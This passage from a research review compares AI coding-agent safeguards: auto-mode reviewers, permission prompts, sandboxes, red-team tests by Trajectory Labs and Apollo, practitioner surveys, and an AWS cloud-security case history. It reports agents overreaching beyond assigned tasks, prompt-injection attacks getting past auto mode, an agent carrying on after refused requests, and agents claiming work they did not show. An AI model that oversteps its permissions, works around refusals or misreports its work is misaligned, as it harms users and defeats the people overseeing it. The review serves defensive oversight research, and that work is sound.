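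Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and this set of tasks. On 682 tasks that other researchers wrote, the same replacement reduced harm only from 14.8% to 10.0%. A snapshot also cannot undo a message that has left the machine, and a malicious program might detect the trial run and wait until it ends.

The published tests of auto mode give very different miss rates:

| Test | Dangerous cases | Missed | Harmless cases blocked |
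|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March, generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4%, on separate traffic |
| Anthropic, March, real cases of Claude going too far | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on separate traffic |
| Anthropic, August, planted commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, limits unstated | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |
| Wu and colleagues, harm hidden in a program | 102 | 62.7% ended in harm | 3.9% |

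The rows do not rank versions of auto mode, because the models and definitions differ, but they do show that the result depends heavily on the commands tested. The 89% is auto mode's result on one set of obvious dangers, and nobody has published a test of people on the harder sets. People might do better on Yang and colleagues' tasks, because a user knows whose files they meant even if they never said so, but the prompt would still have to make clear who owns the files.

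### Rules that users write in advance

Saved rules could spare people from deciding about each action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks. Yan counted the other seven as overreach because they went beyond those tasks, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

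One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the others. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved each action | Model chose when to ask | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
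| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with rules blocked dangerous actions least often. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action. The adjusted gap with the model-assisted group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

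Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so those decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. Even for private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Choosing "never" for that category would have blocked only overreaching actions, although participants could not have known this when they wrote the rule.

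Yan's experiment cannot show why this group approved more. The prompts left out people who had chosen "never" for a category, and those people may have been the most cautious. Their absence could have raised the approval rate among those who were asked, but it does not explain the group's lower overall blocking rate, which includes actions stopped by "never" rules. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, though results were similar for the 94 participants from the original assignment.

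Some approvals were reasonable. At least 84% of the people asked in each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which some travellers would welcome.

Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred ten actions, including all seven that overreached, and participants then approved nearly half of the overreaching actions. If the model had blocked all ten, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three actions the tasks needed. The result is therefore not evidence that automated review works badly.

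People asked to approve each action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, although none of them worked in software. Yan described each action in plain language and showed at most 18 prompts, more than a third of which were worth refusing. Any of these differences could have helped. The results suggest that people can block more overreach when prompts are few and readable.

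### When to ask

If people can give only a limited number of decisions their full attention, it matters when they are asked to decide. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error (0.9<sup>10</sup>). Checking every step wastes time, but checking only at the end means redoing more work after an early mistake.

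Their method estimates the total time *T* to finish a task when the user last confirmed step *i* and will next check at step *j*:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *B*(*j*) + *E*

*C* is the time the check takes, *P* is the chance that every step since *i* is correct, and *B*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from *j* to the end. *E* covers the cases where a step is wrong. For each step that might contain the first error, it is the chance of that error multiplied by the time needed to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task. The program works backwards from the last step and picks the checks that minimize the total expected time.

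Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

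The agent could correct these mistakes, such as choosing the wrong ingredient. Nobody can undo a password leak, so a check meant to prevent one has to come before the action, even if that is inefficient. The schedule also assumes that the person checking will notice the error, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do. Still, each intermediate check took 38% less time than a check at the end because it covered fewer steps. A vendor could therefore group routine work into short stretches for review. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their schedule with a prompt at every step, which is closer to how manual approval works in coding agents.

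### The evaluations Anthropic commissioned

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than from auto mode.

The 720 attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. Even with zero successes in 72 independent scenarios, the true success rate could still be about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in the companies' browser products. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that, by Rehberger's account, usually got past auto mode.

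Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot that inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response and reports that its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% was measured partly on attacks that Apollo had already shared with Anthropic. On a set that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, and neither company reports how the changes affected false alarms. Apollo also asked what counts as a user authorising an action, which was the main difficulty in Yang and colleagues' tasks.

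### Choosing between prompts, a reviewer and a sandbox

None of these experiments directly compared an ordinary sandbox with prompts and an automated reviewer. But they make it hard to defend asking users to approve every command as a product's main protection. Replacing these approval prompts with an automated reviewer probably makes most users safer from clearly dangerous commands, even if Anthropic's experiment exaggerates the difference.

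An automated reviewer is weak protection on its own because it can miss harm that isn't visible in the command's text. A sandbox can still contain much of that harm, as in the earlier example of a malicious package, but the project's own files also need a snapshot or other backup. Willison reached a similar conclusion after reading Anthropic's results and preferred to keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach.

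A sandbox on the developer's machine would offer little protection in Yang and colleagues' tasks. If an agent holds credentials that can delete a coworker's files on a shared system, isolating the laptop does not change what those credentials allow. Narrower credentials and clear limits in the user's request would help. So would asking the user first, if the confirmation prompt said whose files the agent was about to delete.

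The evidence therefore favours combining these controls. A vendor could turn the sandbox on by default, use an automated reviewer for actions that need to leave it, and prompt the user only for decisions that depend on what they want. Codex can already work this way. With its default sandbox, its optional reviewer handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. By default, Claude Code uses a reviewer but no sandbox, so it relies more on the reviewer's judgement.

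Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its own experiment gives little reason to rely on an ordinary permission prompt for this. A separate review that explains the change's effect in plain language before anything irreversible happens would be closer to the conditions in which Yan's participants did better.

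## Interviews and surveys: how practitioners explain their permission choices

An experiment can show that somebody approved a dangerous command, but not why. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners for their reasons. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work. They then turned the recurring answers into a survey. Of the 115 practitioners who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

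### Who took part

The 18 interviewees came from the researchers' professional contacts. Half worked in Sweden, and 13 worked for companies with more than 500 employees. The team recruited survey respondents through industry contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social networks, and asked interviewees to share the survey. Nobody was paid. People who volunteer for an unpaid survey about permission prompts have probably thought about the prompts more than most developers, so the results may overstate how carefully developers read them.

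The survey also ended early for anyone who had never noticed an agent asking for permission. This excluded eight people, some of whom may have always used bypass mode or had an employer who configured the agent for them. Counting all eight as approving by default would raise the share who do so from 20.6% to about 26%.

### What they said about prompts

Respondents could choose several answers, so the percentages overlap.

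| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant access in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant access if they trust the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
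| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant root access, which gives full control of a machine | 56.1% |
| Would never allow deletion | 23.4% |

Fewer than half of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, yet 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions. At least 24 people therefore said they pay close attention but did not say they read requests carefully. They may mean that they watch for risky requests and approve the rest. About a third said they check which file a request names, and a quarter said they look at the command or title.

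The interviews suggest why developers stop paying attention to permission requests. One developer worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing and just test the result. A third, who sometimes went straight to bypass mode, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using an agent.

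### Visible work, personal projects and sandboxes

Interviewees mostly judged an agent by what they could see, such as changed files, logs and the finished program. One stepped in when an agent claimed to have done something but did not show the changes. In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agent was doing, but 62.6% doubted whether agents always do what they claim.

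This way of checking works for faulty code, which stays in the project where somebody can find it. It is much weaker against a leaked password, because the finished program can look normal. The effect of refusing a request can also be unclear. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent may have found a permitted alternative, and suggest that products let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

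Three interviewees and 30.8% of survey respondents were stricter at work than on personal projects. This is understandable, since a mistake at work can affect colleagues and customers. But a developer's own habits matter more on a personal computer, which usually has no administrator to enforce a sandbox and may hold the owner's email and bank logins.

Three interviewees also paid less attention to prompts when the agent ran in a controlled environment. That is reasonable for actions the sandbox contains, but some products, including Codex by default, prompt mainly when an action would go beyond the sandbox. A user who has stopped reading prompts because of the sandbox could then approve an action outside its protection. The safety of this habit also depends on what the sandbox allows, and some interviewees relied on safeguards their employer had provided.

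### Why answers and logs can differ

Nearly half of these respondents said they read requests carefully. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to the Anthropic figure that Salerno and colleagues cite, or 97% according to Anthropic's later August announcement. These rates are compatible with careful reading if nearly all requests are harmless. However, testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which is harder to reconcile with the survey. Several explanations are possible even if the respondents answered honestly.

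The testers differed from the survey respondents and had no code of their own at risk. People can also read a command carefully and still miss the danger, especially if the command is unfamiliar. When asked about their habits, people probably recall the requests they stopped to consider more readily than the dozens they approved in between. Somebody who reads the first ten prompts of the day and skims the next fifty could honestly choose both answers in the survey.

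Survey percentages are based on people and log percentages on prompts or sessions, so they can differ for the same group of developers. If five developers each read 20 prompts a day carefully and five others each approve 100 without reading them carefully, half of the developers are careful, but only a sixth of the prompts get a careful reading.

A larger survey has the same difficulty. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on about 1,100 responses from late April, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they block unapproved system changes. But in Anthropic's logs, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Both can be true if a minority of heavy users start many of those sessions. Stack Overflow also does not make clear whether the 63% includes respondents who do not use agents at work (41% of the total).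 If it does, many of them may have said "never" because they had no agent to run.

Salerno and colleagues warn that their figures are self-reported. The best check would be to compare the answers with logs from developers' own machines, but the study had none. They also cite an eye-tracking study of code review in which developers' stated intentions did not match their behaviour. The survey is therefore better evidence of what developers consider risky than of how often they read a prompt.

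### Oversight before and after the prompt

Permission prompts are only one part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. All three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the participants, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's work, and identified four forms of oversight:

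- **Control in advance:** configuring the agent and giving it standing instructions.
- **Planning together:** agreeing on an approach and dividing the work into small tasks.
- **Monitoring:** watching the agent work and stepping in if it goes wrong.
- **Review afterwards:** reading the changes and running tests.

Everyone saw a need to constrain agents, but only some put much effort into settings. One developer kept updating a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default mode and said, "I have not messed around with the configurations too much". A third had asked another team to connect the agent and did not think the people using it could choose the model. For the last two, other people had made most of the containment decisions.

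Participants also relied more on prompts to the model than on lasting instructions. The model can misinterpret or fail to follow either, so neither is containment in the strict sense.

Participants rarely watched an agent as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because participants gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. A year later, 69.2% of respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, while 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. This does not establish that monitoring became more common, because the survey reached a different group and somebody who steps in only twice a month could still say they intervene when necessary.

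Participants discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight, and their reviews involved shortcuts. Some developers treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, skimmed the output, or trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

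Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can check. That is a fair description of code review, where a missed bug can often be fixed later, but the shortcuts are poor substitutes for a security boundary. In the earlier example of a malicious package, the plan would look sensible and the tests could pass while the package's code copied a key.

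### Who owns agent security inside an organisation

Developers can describe their own settings, but many cannot say who in the company is supposed to set the limits. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the most detailed survey on that question, in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, questioned 228 IT and security professionals in January. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The report leaves out how the Alliance recruited respondents and how many people declined.

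| Answer | Decides how agents log in and what they can access | Held responsible after an unwanted action |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | 28%, together with IT |
| IT | 19% | Counted with security |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| Identity and access team | 9% | Not reported |
| Business or product owners | Not reported | 18% |
| Several teams jointly | Not reported | 9% |
| The user who started the agent | Not reported | 6% |
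| No clear owner, or unsure | 9% (no clear owner) | 15% (unsure) |

Security and IT teams decide on access in 47% of these organisations but are held responsible in only 28%. Some of the responsibility apparently falls to the business teams that wanted the agent. Very little falls to the user, although Claude Code requires users to accept responsibility before they first use bypass mode. The vendor is not among the reported answers.

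Most respondents could name a main owner of agents' access in their own organisation, although different organisations had chosen different teams. Only 9% reported no clear owner, and even if the 14% missing from the published answers were all unsure, the total would be 23%. These results do not support Help Net Security's headline, "Who owns AI agent access? At most companies, nobody knows". Baron's conclusion that no single team owns agents' access describes organisations as a group.

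The order of those teams is also uncertain. With 228 respondents, a gap of seven percentage points between security and development could easily be due to chance, even in a random sample. Security staff may also be more likely to name their own department.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the press release for the survey, also overstates the share of organisations using agents in production. It gives 85%, but the report states that 18% use no agents at all, so the share cannot be above 82%.

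ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, security and governance, asked more than 3,400 people the broader question of who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. The board or executives were named by 28%, the head of information or technology by 18%, and the head of security by 13%, while 20% did not know. These answers do not conflict with the Alliance's, because an executive can be accountable for a system whose permissions an engineer sets.

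Only 36% of the poll's respondents said that people approve most AI actions beforehand, and 56% did not know how quickly they could stop an AI system after a security incident. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI governance, so it benefits from showing that organisations need them. Its questions cover AI in general, including chatbots that cannot take actions.

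### Who is missing

Small firms barely appear in the interviews. Only one of the 18 people Salerno and colleagues interviewed worked at a company with 50 or fewer employees, and Dhanorkar and colleagues sought heavy users in well-resourced organisations.

Official statistics help a little. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's DSIT and Home Office, covered a representative sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. More than half were micro businesses. About 31% of the sample were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices for AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans.

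The survey found that 44% of micro businesses use an outside cyber security provider, though it did not ask about agents or who was responsible for securing them. In those firms, the person who limits an agent may be a contractor. The Alliance's published results do not include that answer.

Non-programmers are also missing from the interviews, although many now use agents. In the Stack Overflow survey, half of senior executives reported using agents at work every day, compared with 40% of full-stack developers, but the published results do not break down the autopilot answers by job. Yan studied people outside the software industry, recruited through the testing platform UserTesting, but the experiment measured how they handled a simulated day, not how they use their own agents.

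Neither interview study set out to recruit people who build containment tools. These builders' reasons come from posts and release notes they chose to publish, which leave out developers who wrote a sandbox for themselves and never released it, or who gave up on one because it kept breaking their work.

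## Case history: how cloud providers and customers divided security

Companies faced a similar question about who should set limits when they began renting computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Early customers often assumed that AWS would protect whatever they stored with it, according to SiliconANGLE's analyst commentary *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026). AWS corrected this assumption with the shared responsibility model, a written division of duties that became standard across the industry.

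### Where the line runs

AWS calls its own share security "of" the cloud and the customer's share security "in" the cloud. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs customers' virtual machines. Customers look after their data, decide who may use it and configure the services they rent. The line moves with the kind of service:

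| | Rented machine, such as Amazon EC2 | Managed storage, such as Amazon S3 | Finished software, such as web email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Data and who may use it | Customer | Customer | Customer |

A company that moves its files from a rented machine to S3 no longer has to update an operating system, but it still decides who can read the files. An archived version of AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* from March 2019 grouped S3 with rented machines and left "all of the necessary security configuration" to customers. The current page groups S3 with services for which AWS runs the operating system and platform. Permissions are the customer's job in both versions, and most of the trouble with S3 came from permissions.

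### Deep Root Analytics

S3 keeps files in containers called buckets. A new bucket has always been private, but its owner can open it to other people or to the whole internet.

Deep Root Analytics, a data firm working for the Republican National Committee, left a cloud storage bucket open to the public in 2017. On 12 June Chris Vickery, an analyst at the security company UpGuard, found that anyone who entered the right web address could download its files. UpGuard's *The RNC Files* (2017) describes 1.1 terabytes of data on about 198 million Americans, including names, home addresses, birth dates and predictions of their political views. Deep Root closed the bucket on 14 June, shortly after Vickery notified federal authorities.

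Another 24 terabytes in the same store were not public, so somebody at Deep Root knew how to restrict access. The firm's founder, Alex Lundry, said a change to its security settings on 1 June had exposed the data, according to Channel Futures' *Faulty AWS S3 Configuration Exposes Personal Data of 198M U.S. Voters*. UpGuard, which sells services that find such mistakes, said the data had been public for an unknown period.

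Colon's *GOP Contractor Exposes 198 Million Voter Records* quotes the company as saying, "We take full responsibility for this situation." That fits AWS's model, since the company, AWS's customer, had opened its own bucket and the storage service had worked as designed. But the model divides duties only between provider and customer, and the voters whose data leaked had no say in how either company handled it.

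### From warnings to a default

AWS had known for years that some customers' S3 storage buckets were open to the public. In early 2013, the security firm Rapid7 checked 12,328 buckets and found that 1,951 were public (Prince, 2013, *Amazon S3 Users Exposing Data to Public Due to Bad ‘Bucket’ Settings*). By then AWS was already emailing the owners of open buckets, according to Securosis, a research firm that had deliberately made one of its buckets public.

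AWS then took four larger steps, each of which left less for the customer to do.

| Date | What AWS did | What customers still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Emailed owners a list of their publicly readable buckets | Read the email and check each bucket |
| November 2017 | Put a "Public" label beside open buckets in its web console | Visit the console and notice the label |
| November 2018 | Released a free control called Block Public Access, already on for new buckets made in the console | Turn it on for existing buckets and for those that software created |
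| April 2023 | Turned the control on for every new bucket | Turn it on for older buckets |

The July email explained that other customers had recently exposed data by accident. AWSInsider (2017) took the email's text from a Reddit post, and iTnews' *AWS warns users about open S3 buckets* confirms that such emails went out. AWS's *New Amazon S3 Encryption & Security Features* announced the console label. According to TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security*, none of the 2017 measures seemed to work.

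Before 2018, one mistaken permission could make an Amazon S3 bucket public. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* describes a control introduced that year, which can reject new public permissions and ignore existing ones. An administrator can apply it to a whole account, and changing a single bucket's settings does not override it.

Since 2023, customers who want to make a new bucket public have had to remove the block before granting public access. Anyone who tries to set a public policy without removing the block gets an error. If Deep Root's bucket had had this protection, the settings change of 1 June would probably not have exposed it.

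AWS was already recommending the block in 2018 for everything except web hosting, but took more than four years to make it universal. *Heads-Up*, AWS's announcement of the change, suggests that the company was cautious partly because some customers' scripts created public buckets and would stop working unless somebody rewrote them. AWS gave about four months' notice, began the change on 5 April 2023 and completed it that month (AWS, 2023).

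Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *Stratosphere*, found 4,769 public buckets in which strangers had left files, most of them apparently to warn the owner that anyone could write there. Buckets with a warning from 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to be closed or deleted by the next scan as other public buckets last updated that year. Buckets with older warnings were less likely to be closed than those with none, perhaps because the owners who were going to respond had already done so. In 46% of cases, the owner kept uploading files after the stranger's upload.

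Cable and colleagues also set up 35 vulnerable test buckets on AWS. Outsiders started probing them within a day, but AWS took four months to send a warning. The researchers had similar buckets with Google and Alibaba and received no warning from either.

### Whether exposure fell

*There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) was the first large academic count of public buckets. The most useful recent figures come from the 2023 and 2024 editions of *State of Cloud Security* by Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring.

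| Measurement | S3 buckets examined | Share public |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, early 2013 | 12,328 | 15.8% |
| Continella and colleagues, June 2018 | 240,461 | 11.0% |
| Cable and colleagues, 2021 | About 1.2 million | About 9% |
| Datadog, October 2023 | Those of its customers | 1.5% |
| Datadog, September 2024 | Those of its customers | 1.48% |

The 9% is calculated from the detailed permission counts in *Stratosphere*. The paper's summary gives the public share as 13%, or 173,000 of 2.1 million buckets across three providers, but 173,000 is about 8% of 2.1 million.

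The fall from 9% to 1.5% doesn't show how much the new default achieved, because the two figures were measured differently. The earlier researchers worked from outside, guessing names or looking for buckets that appeared in internet traffic, which tends to find buckets connected to websites. Those are often public on purpose. Datadog looks inside its customers' accounts and can count private buckets that no outsider would discover. Its customers also pay for security tools, and it acknowledged in 2023 that its sample probably looks better than average. That year it counted only buckets opened through a bucket policy, leaving out those opened through an access control list, the older mechanism that AWS's 2017 emails were about.

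Datadog's figures for the block itself are easier to compare. The block covered 52% of buckets in October 2022, 72% a year later and 79% in September 2024. But between the last two surveys, the share of buckets that were public fell only from 1.5% to 1.48%.

One reason is that blocking public access to a private bucket prevents a future mistake but doesn't reduce the number of buckets that are public today. Tafani-Dereeper (2025) points out in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that the default also didn't apply to older buckets. Datadog's first count of public buckets in this series came six months after the default changed, so it doesn't show how many were public before the change.

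The default can't easily explain the whole jump from 52% to 72% either. If old buckets had stayed as they were, customers would have needed to create about 71 new protected buckets for every 100 they already had. More likely, many customers also turned the block on for existing accounts, or Datadog's mix of customers changed.

Public access fell more clearly on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which began blocking it by default on new storage accounts in November 2023. The share of Azure containers, its equivalent of buckets, that were public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year, and Datadog credits the new default. It is less clear how many containers gained protection, because Datadog's 2024 edition gives the protected share as 42%, while the previous edition gives it as both "two out of five" and 21%.

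All these figures count public buckets, most of which may be harmless. Cable and colleagues found files with sensitive-looking names in 10.6% of them. In 2025 Tenable, another security company, reported sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets, according to CIO Dive. The definitions differ, but both findings suggest that the effect of a modest fall in the public share could be large or negligible, depending on which buckets closed.

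### Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) makes a stolen password much less useful by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Companies commonly create user accounts inside AWS instead of having people log in through the company's own central system. Datadog's 2023 report found that 31% of such accounts with access to the web console had no MFA.

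Suppose 1,000 people have such accounts. If MFA is optional, 690 of them have it, based on Datadog's data. If AWS required MFA without exception, all 1,000 would have it. If MFA were on by default and 5% of people switched it off, 950 would have it, 260 more than when it is optional. The 5% is invented, but the default would still lead to more people having MFA than the optional setting as long as fewer than 31% switched it off.

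Microsoft has a package of settings called security defaults, which requires multi-factor authentication. It began turning the package on for new organisations in 2019 and extended it to older ones from 2022. Organisations could turn it off or use their own rules instead.

In October 2023, Datadog found that only 20% of organisations using Azure had every user sign in with MFA. One exception is enough for an organisation to miss this standard, so gaps were common, but most accounts may still have been protected. If each of 50 employees had a 97% chance of using MFA, all 50 would do so in only about 22% of organisations (0.97<sup>50</sup>). The 20% figure also combines organisations with and without Microsoft's defaults, so it can't be used to measure the defaults' effect.

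### MongoDB and other inherited settings

MongoDB is a database program that many companies install on their own or rented machines. Older versions could accept connections from the internet without a password unless an administrator changed the settings. In January 2017 attackers searched for open MongoDB databases, wiped thousands of them and left notes demanding payment. Continella and colleagues warned the following year that attackers could do the same to writable S3 buckets.

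Since version 3.6, released in late 2017, MongoDB has by default accepted connections only from the machine it runs on. Administrators who open it to a network still have to turn on password checks themselves. In 2023, Datadog found that MongoDB was among the databases most often reachable from the internet, although a reachable database may still require a password.

The cloud provider's defaults matter as well as the program's, because they determine how open a rented machine's network is. Datadog found that 13% of Google's virtual machines were exposed to the internet, compared with 7% of Amazon's and 3% of Microsoft's. It suspects that Google's ready-made firewall rules, which allow remote logins from anywhere, explain much of the difference.

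People also keep an unsafe setting when they could switch to a safer one without disruption. Programs on an Amazon virtual machine can request temporary credentials from a local service, and attackers sometimes trick a web application into requesting them. Amazon released a safer version of the service in 2019 but left the old one available. By September 2024, only 32% of machines required the safer version, although 70% had used nothing else for two weeks. Most owners who still allowed the old version could therefore have turned it off without breaking anything.

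AI services have brought the same problem back. New AI resources in Azure come with long-lived access keys by default, and 97% of organisations leave this unchanged, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). On Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent service, 17% of organisations use the corresponding keys. The two figures aren't directly comparable because an Azure key can exist without anyone using it, though a thief could still use that key.

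### Who should answer for an open bucket

Many commentators blamed customers. After Rapid7's 2013 findings, ITPro's *AWS S3 problems* said, "Amazon is not at fault here, users are, plain and simple". Rapid7 also said that the owner of a public bucket, not Amazon, had created the risk. The argument is strong because S3 buckets were private by default from the start, so somebody had to make each one public. AWS explained how to check a bucket's settings, and it could not know whether a customer's spreadsheet was confidential or meant for publication.

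AWS can be blamed for making it easy to expose data by mistake. It let customers give read access to a group called "Authenticated User", which included anyone with an AWS account, as Censys' *It's Raining Buckets* explains. Anyone could open an account for free, but customers could reasonably think the group meant only their own staff. Cable and colleagues found 636 private AWS buckets whose permissions anyone could rewrite, and none at Google or Alibaba. They blame the complexity of AWS, which had more than 100 types of permission, compared with Google's 14.

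Alibaba offered only three settings, yet 70 of the 123 public Alibaba buckets whose permissions the researchers could read allowed anyone to add or delete files. The sample is small and probably unusual, but it suggests that people can choose badly even when they have few options.

Deep Root caused its own exposure and was right to accept responsibility for it, but AWS was in a better position to prevent the next one. AWS could add a second step for millions of buckets at once, while each customer could fix only its own. AWS has also said that most applications need neither public buckets nor access control lists, which makes the long wait harder to defend. It also makes "customer error" a poor reason for a provider to stop looking for a safer default.

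### Where the comparison with agents holds and fails

The lesson applies best to the settings around an agent, such as whether a sandbox is on, which folders it exposes and which sites it can contact, because people can inspect these settings and vendors can set them in advance. Claude Code's sandbox is now optional, roughly as Block Public Access was in 2018.

Agent vendors may be able to move faster than AWS did. AWS changed the default only for new buckets, whereas Anthropic's switch to auto mode also reached many existing users. A vendor that turned on a sandbox by default in the same way would reach many existing installations too.

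AWS uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to work out whether a bucket's permissions make it public. The answer depends only on the permissions, so it stays the same until somebody changes them. No similar check can establish that a model will never follow a malicious instruction. Even Claude Code's automated reviewer gave different answers when Yang and colleagues repeated the same actions.

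Customers also cannot examine or repair the model, just as they cannot repair the software that runs AWS's virtual machines. AWS is responsible for that software, so by the same reasoning the lab should be responsible for the model. But AWS can usually fix a flaw in its software with an update, whereas a lab that makes its model more resistant to prompt injection still cannot promise that the next attack will fail. Customers therefore have to plan for failures in a part of the system they do not control.

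Permissions are also a less complete protection for agents than for cloud storage. If the wrong person can read a bucket, correcting the permissions fixes the problem. But an agent can do harm even when every permission is set correctly, as in the earlier example of the agent that deleted too many emails. SiliconANGLE makes the same point and argues for assigning responsibility along the chain from a request to its consequences, instead of by layers of technology.

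Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from a security company, adapts the three cloud categories to AI. It treats a standalone assistant as finished software, with the vendor responsible for the platform and the customer for access and use. Coding agents such as Claude Code do not fit neatly into these categories when they run on a laptop, because Anthropic writes the program and trains the model, but the commands run on a machine that the customer owns and configures.

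A strict default would disrupt agent users' work more than it disrupted that of AWS's customers. Most applications work well with a private bucket, but a coding agent with no network access cannot download a package, and one with no access to files cannot do anything useful. If the default blocks too much ordinary work, people will turn it off, so a vendor would need to measure how many do before claiming that it protects users.

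## Frameworks, contracts and law: how responsibility for agents is assigned on paper

In 2026, several organisations wrote voluntary frameworks that divide security duties for agents, much as AWS had done for cloud customers. These can help a company work out who should fix a weakness, but contracts and law determine who pays when an agent causes a loss.

### CoSAI's one accountable party per component

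The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project at the standards body OASIS. Its board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on 26 May. The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Each component within a layer should have exactly one accountable party.

The accountable party answers for the result, while a "responsible" party does the work. For example, CoSAI makes the cloud platform responsible for access management and the organisation using the system accountable for it, so that organisation answers for who can log in even if another company runs the login service. Each of the 17 rows in CoSAI's four component tables has one accountable party.

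CoSAI's main example is a customer service chatbot connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past its guardrails, and the chatbot reveals customers' personal data. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties:

| Party | Accountable for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting its known weaknesses |
| Cloud or platform provider | Protections in the infrastructure, such as isolating one customer's processes from another's |
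| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and limits on the data the chatbot can reach |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and responding to incidents |

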